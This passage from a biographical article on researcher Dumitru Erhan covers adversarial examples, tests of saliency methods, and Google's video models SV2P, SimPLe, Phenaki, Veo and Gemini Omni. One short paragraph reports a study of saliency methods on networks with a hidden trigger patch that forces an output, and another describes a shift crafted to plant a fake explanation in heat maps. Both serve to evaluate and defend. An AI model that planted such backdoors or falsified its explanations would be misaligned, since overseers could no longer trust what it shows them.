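Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can alter an image to activate many features slightly. If twenty features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.2 and the altered image raises each by 0.1, the reading for *j* rises by 0.4 even though the image contains nothing resembling *j*. Gorton and Lewis ran three experiments on toy models and ResNet-18 for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. Superposition would also explain why the changes look like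 noise, since they combine many unrelated features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines this with Ilyas's account. Training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its fragile features, so fewer features share the same space and they overlap less. The dropped features had interfered with others more, on average, than the ones the network kept. Elimadi still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question. The problem also affects current systems that process images and text together, which are the subject of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

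In 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) named *Intriguing properties of neural networks* runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which covered papers from 2013 and 2014. ICLR credited the paper with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences. The winner was *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling.

### The constant-shift test

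The 2013 paper found little use in inspecting single units and more promise in methods that identify which parts of an input led to a decision. These saliency methods score each pixel, and researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the image. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so a map that looks convincing may still be wrong. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test that does not require the correct scores. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and Sara Hooker contributed equally, and Erhan was seventh of the eight authors, who worked at Google Brain and TU Berlin.

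Their principle, input invariance, is that a change to the input that doesn't affect the network shouldn't affect the explanation. For example, a single unit with weight 2, bias 0 and input 3 has an output of 6. One common method multiplies the gradient, here 2, by the input, which gives a score of 6. Adding 1 to every input and subtracting 2 from the bias leaves the output at 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 and the gradient at 2, but the score rises to 2 × 4 = 8. In general, if *m* is the shift and *w* the weights, changing the first layer's bias from *b* to *b* − *w*ᵀ*m* cancels the shift for every input.

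Kindermans and colleagues compared two versions of an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3 per cent accurate. They also tried input shifts that varied across the image, such as a checkered pattern.

| Method | Same scores after a uniform shift | Same scores after a patterned shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | Yes |
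| Gradient × input | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | Yes | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes | Yes |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the image being explained, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of each earlier layer, back to the pixels. PatternAttribution works similarly but takes its reference point from how the inputs vary in the data, so adding a constant shift to the inputs doesn't affect the result.

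A shift can produce an explanation chosen in advance. In the one-unit example, adding 2 to the input of 3 gives a gradient-times-input score of 2 × 5 = 10, and other shifts give other scores. In the same way, the researchers chose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the heat map for an MNIST digit, limiting it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared with gradient times input, both versions of integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation.

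One objection to the test is that it shifts the input but not the reference point. In the one-unit example, integrated gradients with a reference of 0 gives (3 − 0) × 2 = 6 before the shift and (4 − 0) × 2 = 8 after it. If the reference also moves from 0 to 1, the score stays at (4 − 1) × 2 = 6. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) compares such shifts to converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, where the reference temperature needs converting too. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) called the test's comparison unfair because the reference stays fixed. Tan recovered the original scores by moving the zero reference along with a uniform shift, but did not recover them with a cross-shaped shift. By the definition of integrated gradients, the original scores should return whenever the biases cancel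 the shift exactly, so the failure probably came from how Tan adjusted the network.

Kindermans and his co-authors had anticipated much of this. They agreed that normalizing the data first to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods. But they replied that this only corrects for shifts one already knows about, and that the methods do not determine the right reference point. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might miss a similar distortion in the explanation of a speech or text model.

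Choosing a reference is difficult even without any shift. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagined a medical model and a patient with a fatal blood sugar level of 0. If the reference is also 0, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no importance, because the patient's level does not differ from the reference. For the same reason, it gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale when the reference image is black.

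Some of the conflict is unavoidable. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved that no method that scores only the inputs can, in general, have two desirable properties at once: the scores account for the whole output (completeness), and they stay the same wherever the network behaves as one fixed linear function. They solved this by scoring the biases as well. In the shifted example, the input then gets 8 and the bias −2, which add up to the output of 6.

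### Removing pixels and retraining

The shift test can show that a method is unreliable, but a method can pass it without finding the pixels that matter. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Been Kim, all at Google Brain, set out to measure directly whether methods find those pixels. Erhan was the second author.

An older test deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest and checked how far the network's accuracy fell. But accuracy may fall whichever pixels are deleted, because the network has never processed images full of blank pixels. Hooker's team therefore replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. They called this test ROAR,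 for "remove and retrain".

On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 per cent of intact images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop in the older test therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network had been trained on. The researchers confirmed this with an artificial data set of 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if informative inputs were being removed first, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

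The main experiments used ImageNet and sets of food and bird photographs, with 10 to 90 per cent of pixels removed and five networks trained for each setting. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative signals) reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. These methods also did no better than a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

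SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to an image 15 times and averages the resulting scores, did no better than random either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. If a pixel's scores are 3 and −3, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while the other two give it 9. But squaring a single set of scores brought only a small gain, so squaring alone does not explain the result. The authors left the cause to future work.

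Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee questioned whether ROAR measures the right thing. They described a network that uses one of two nearly identical features and ignores the other. A method that correctly points to the first feature would be "true to the model" but not "true to the data", and it would fail the test because the retrained network could switch to the second. Hooker and her co-authors had acknowledged that they were evaluating a different network from the one they were explaining. They argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a ranking, and that testing several levels of removal would expose duplicate information once all the copies were gone. This only partly answers the objection, because a faithful method could still score badly at every level before that.

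A second criticism, reported in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), is that the test favours blurry heat maps. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, so it should not improve the score. Hooker's team had noticed that the winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels, so part of their advantage may come from the shape of their maps. The test also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long. Integrated gradients did poorly in that comparison too.

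Other tests have avoided retraining. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a paper with some of the same authors but not Erhan, checked whether the maps change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones. Another approach is to build in a known answer. *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test of 16 saliency methods on networks with a hidden trigger, a patch in the image that forces a particular output. Most methods were closer to the true location of the patch than an edge detector was, but only one consistently beat a blank map. A blank map is hard to beat if the patch is small, because it is correct for almost every pixel.

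## Video generation and leadership at Google DeepMind, 2017–2026

From 2017, Erhan worked at Google Brain on predicting video when more than one continuation is possible. For example, a video of a robot arm pushing a toy can continue in many ways, because the picture does not show how heavy the toy is or how far it will slide. The usual training methods treat only one continuation as correct. Erhan later helped lead Google DeepMind's work on video generation models.

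### Sampling one future at a time

Many earlier networks learned to predict video by minimizing the squared error of every pixel. If a white ball on a black background is equally likely to move left or right, a pixel on the left will be either 1 (white) or 0 (black). Predicting either 1 or 0 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 always gives 0.25. The network therefore minimizes its error by predicting a grey smear over both positions, even though the ball will appear in only one of them.

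*Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues, 2017) presented SV2P, a method that predicts one possible continuation of a video at a time. Mohammad Babaeizadeh of the University of Illinois, who did part of the work as an intern at Google Brain, was the first of five authors and Erhan the third. The network takes in the earlier frames and a list of random numbers, *z*, which are latent variables that stand for whatever the frames don't show, such as a toy's weight. To make a prediction, the program draws *z* from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and generates the frames that follow, so a new draw gives a different continuation.

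The hard part is getting the network to use *z* at all. During training, a second network, the inference network, processes the whole video, including the frames to be predicted, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in *z*. The loss is

*L* = −E[log *p*(future frames | past frames, *z*)] + *D*(*q* ‖ *p*).

E is the average over values of *z* drawn from *q*, the inference network's distribution. The first term falls as the predicted frames become more accurate. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the standard normal distribution *p*. For a single number with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it equals ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − log *σ*²). A mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 give a divergence of 0, but then *z* carries no information about the video. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give 0.82, which is worthwhile only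 if the information in *z* reduces the first term by more than that.

When the researchers gave the inference network only the earlier frames, the predicting network did not use *z*, which contained nothing new. Training everything at once usually had the same result. They then trained in three phases: first the predicting network with random values of *z*, then both networks without the second term of the loss, and finally both with that term slowly increased. Over five runs, this consistently gave a lower error than training all at once.

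Babaeizadeh's team first tried SV2P on artificial videos in which a shape starts in the centre and moves in one of eight directions. Given only the first frame, an earlier network without latent variables predicted the average of all eight. SV2P predicted different directions in different samples and never one outside the eight, though some predictions still blended two or more.

The team then used videos of robot arms and of people moving about a room. For each test video, they generated 100 predictions and scored the one closest, pixel by pixel, to what had really happened. SV2P beat the earlier network, and on robot videos it needed only about three predictions on average to do so. But the earlier network had one attempt at each video, while the researchers picked SV2P's best attempt by comparing its predictions with the real video. The score therefore measures whether the true future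 is among the predictions, not whether a typical prediction is good. More randomness alone did not produce a high score, since video pixel networks, a rival method that also had 100 attempts, did worse. A plausible prediction could also score badly if it differed from what happened, and in one case the worst of the 100 was a fairly sharp video of a man spinning in his chair, which he had not done.

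The researchers also compared sampling *z* once per video with sampling it for every frame. Sampling once worked better for the videos of people, where the same action continues throughout a clip. Sampling for every frame usually worked better when the prediction ran longer than the training videos.

*Stochastic Future Prediction in Real World Driving Scenarios* (2022) names SV2P and SVG, a 2018 method by Emily Denton and Rob Fergus, as the first to represent uncertainty in video with latent variables. Babaeizadeh and colleagues claimed only that SV2P was the first such model to predict several frames of real-world video, because others had already used latent variables for single frames and synthetic images.

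### Learning Atari games inside a predicted video

Erhan's website lists model-based reinforcement learning as a use for his video work at Google Brain. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The best programs for Atari games needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps, equivalent to weeks of play. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) let the program practise inside a predicted video of the game. Erhan was seventh of the fourteen authors, four of whom shared first place. Their method, SimPLe, uses a world model of the game, a network that takes the last four frames and an action and predicts the next frame and the reward. The program plays the real game, trains the world model on the recording, practises inside the model, and then plays another 6,400 real steps. After 15 rounds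 it had taken 102,400 real steps, just under two hours of play, and 15.2 million simulated ones. Because small errors in the predicted frames accumulate, each practice run lasted only about 50 steps and started from a frame of real play. SimPLe also used latent variables, stored as bits. In *Kung Fu Master*, for example, nothing on the screen shows which opponents will come next, and the model drew one possible group sharply instead of blurring several together.

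A 2018 survey had found no clear demonstration of planning with a learned model of Atari games. Kaiser's team tested SimPLe on 26 games that existing methods could learn. In more than half of them, Rainbow, a leading method without a world model, needed at least twice as much play to reach the same score, and in *Freeway* more than ten times as much. Part of SimPLe's advantage came from how the team had tuned Rainbow. When other researchers later retuned Rainbow for short training, each method did better in 13 games. SimPLe's scores also varied widely between runs, and by 500,000 steps PPO, another method without a world model, had caught up. The experiments show that a program can learn a game mostly from predicted video, but not that this is the most efficient way.

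A network can also produce sharp predictions by repeating its training videos. Erhan and his collaborators studied this overfitting in a later project, FitVid, and according to AI Engineer, they altered the training images to reduce it.

### Phenaki

In *Phenaki* (2022), Ruben Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues moved from continuing existing videos to generating them from text. Villegas, Babaeizadeh and Pieter-Jan Kindermans, who had also worked on the constant-shift test, contributed equally, and Erhan was the last of nine authors. Phenaki converts video into tokens, each representing a small patch of the picture over a few frames. A token depends only on its own and earlier frames, so the video can have any length. To generate a clip, Phenaki starts with blank tokens and predicts them all at once with a network. It keeps some of the predictions, blanks the rest and repeats, typically 12 to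 48 times. To extend the clip, it converts the last few frames back into tokens and generates what follows, using the same prompt or a new one. In one example, a teddy bear swims in the sea at San Francisco, dives among colourful fish, and turns into a panda when the prompt changes to describe one. The training clips lasted 1.4 seconds, but Phenaki could generate videos lasting minutes.

Phenaki makes longer videos by adding prompts. *BioVid* (2026), a paper on generating videos of biological behaviour, points out that Phenaki did not learn how long events last.

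Captioned videos were scarce, so the main model learned from about 450 million captioned images as well as about 15 million captioned videos. It learned things from the images that the videos lacked, such as what a pencil drawing looks like, but training on them also made the motion worse. Villegas and his co-authors scored generated images and videos by how far they were from real ones, so lower scores were better.

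| Share of images in training | Distance for videos | Distance for images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168.9 | 53.9 |
| 20 per cent | 198.4 | 29.4 |
| 50 per cent | 239.7 | 30.5 |

Raising the share of still images in Phenaki's training data from 20 to 50 per cent made the videos worse without improving the images, and the main model used 20 per cent. On Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions, Phenaki scored 3.84 for video (lower is better) without having trained on the collection. The best earlier system, which had trained on it, scored 7.05. Phenaki's individual frames were less realistic, scoring 37.74 against that system's 28.46.

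Villegas and colleagues did not release the model, its code or its data. They were concerned that people could make videos of others without their consent, and that some of the training images were biased, violent or pornographic.

### From a moonshot to Veo and Gemini Omni

Google Brain's video research became an exploratory "moonshot" programme in 2018. Erhan discussed its history with Logan Kilpatrick in *How a Moonshot Led to Google DeepMind's Veo 3* (2025), an episode of the podcast Google AI: Release Notes, and he is identified as co-lead of Veo in its description. According to a machine-written retelling of the episode, the group began with video prediction partly because a robot could use it to predict the results of its actions. Prediction is also a better-defined problem than generating video from text, because the existing frames establish the objects, lighting and camera angle.

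Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023, and the combined laboratory released Veo in May 2024 and Veo 2 in December. According to the retelling, the first Veo was mainly a research showcase, and Veo 2 was good and efficient enough to offer to many users. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, wrote detailed captions for the training videos, and Veo learned to generate videos from such captions. As with Phenaki, the team added still images to the training data because images show a wider range of things than videos do.

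Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates sound together with video. Google DeepMind's Paige Bailey demonstrated its dialogue and lip movements in AI Engineer's *Veo 3 for developers*. At a 2026 conference panel, recorded in AI Engineer's *Generative Media Beyond the Demo*, Erhan said it makes sense for one model to generate both because speaking produces the sound and the lip movement together. Earlier systems often generated the pictures first and then adjusted the lips to fit separate audio, with poor results. Erhan believed Veo 3 was the first model to generate sound and video jointly.

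According to AI Engineer's profile of Erhan, Google DeepMind credits him among Veo 3's research and engineering contributors. Neither the profile nor the podcast's description gives the date he became co-lead of Veo or describes his work on the first two versions.

By the time of the panel he was co-leading Gemini Omni, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2026. It generates video from any combination of text, images, video and audio, and users can edit the result by describing the changes they want. Editing adds a difficulty because the model has to make the change and leave everything else as it was. Lanquist (2026) interviewed three members of the team about Gemini Omni Flash, the model's first release, for the Google article *Omni experts share what excites them most about the model*. One of them was Babaeizadeh, who had worked with Erhan on SV2P, SimPLe and Phenaki.

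### Evaluation, world models and the future

Erhan told the AI Engineer panel about an experiment on whether generated videos could be better than real ones. His team wrote descriptions of real videos, used Omni to generate new versions from them, and asked people to compare each pair. People largely preferred the generated versions. Erhan did not consider this a good result. The generated clips were sharper, with stronger contrast and more pleasing skin tones, but they were "not more realistic" and not necessarily more useful. He concluded that people's preferences are an unreliable guide to what a model should be trained to do.

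He did not say how many viewers there were or how strong their preference was, and the statement about realism was his own judgement rather than the result of a separate test. His concern is still plausible, because viewers compared only how the videos looked and did not have to do anything with them. The problem here was the human ratings, which in the work on Show and Tell had exposed the weakness of an automatic score. The panel also said that the model tended to put wedding rings on people's hands, a fault the developers had missed until a user pointed it out.

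Tests of whether generated objects obey the laws of physics seem more objective, but Erhan and Kilpatrick discussed their limits in the podcast. According to the machine-written retelling, such tests are useful for training robots but are a poor measure of what most users want, since many popular clips show impossible things, such as interviews with yetis.

The two also discussed Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive worlds, and whether a world model should predict pixels or concepts, which are abstract descriptions of objects and how they relate. Developers can check predicted pixels against real video, but predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, much of it on details that do not matter. Concepts are more compact and better suited to planning far ahead, but developers have no recording of the correct concepts to check against. The retelling presents the question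 as open, with a place for both. Erhan has worked on both kinds. SV2P and SimPLe predict pixels directly. In another project, which AI Engineer describes, he and his collaborators trained a network to predict how an abstract representation would change, then used the first frame to help turn it back into pictures.

Erhan told the panel that Google DeepMind would probably still have several models six months later, because a fast image generator and a model for 30-second 4K videos have different requirements. He thought they would probably all be one model in five years. His colleague Nicole Brichtova agreed that specialized models would remain useful for now, and said that the name Omni was meant to hint at a Gemini that takes in and produces every kind of media. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind still listed Gemini Omni, Veo, Genie and the image model Nano Banana separately on its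 home page.

Apart from the concerns about misuse in *Phenaki*, Erhan has made no known public statement on AI risk, safety or governance.
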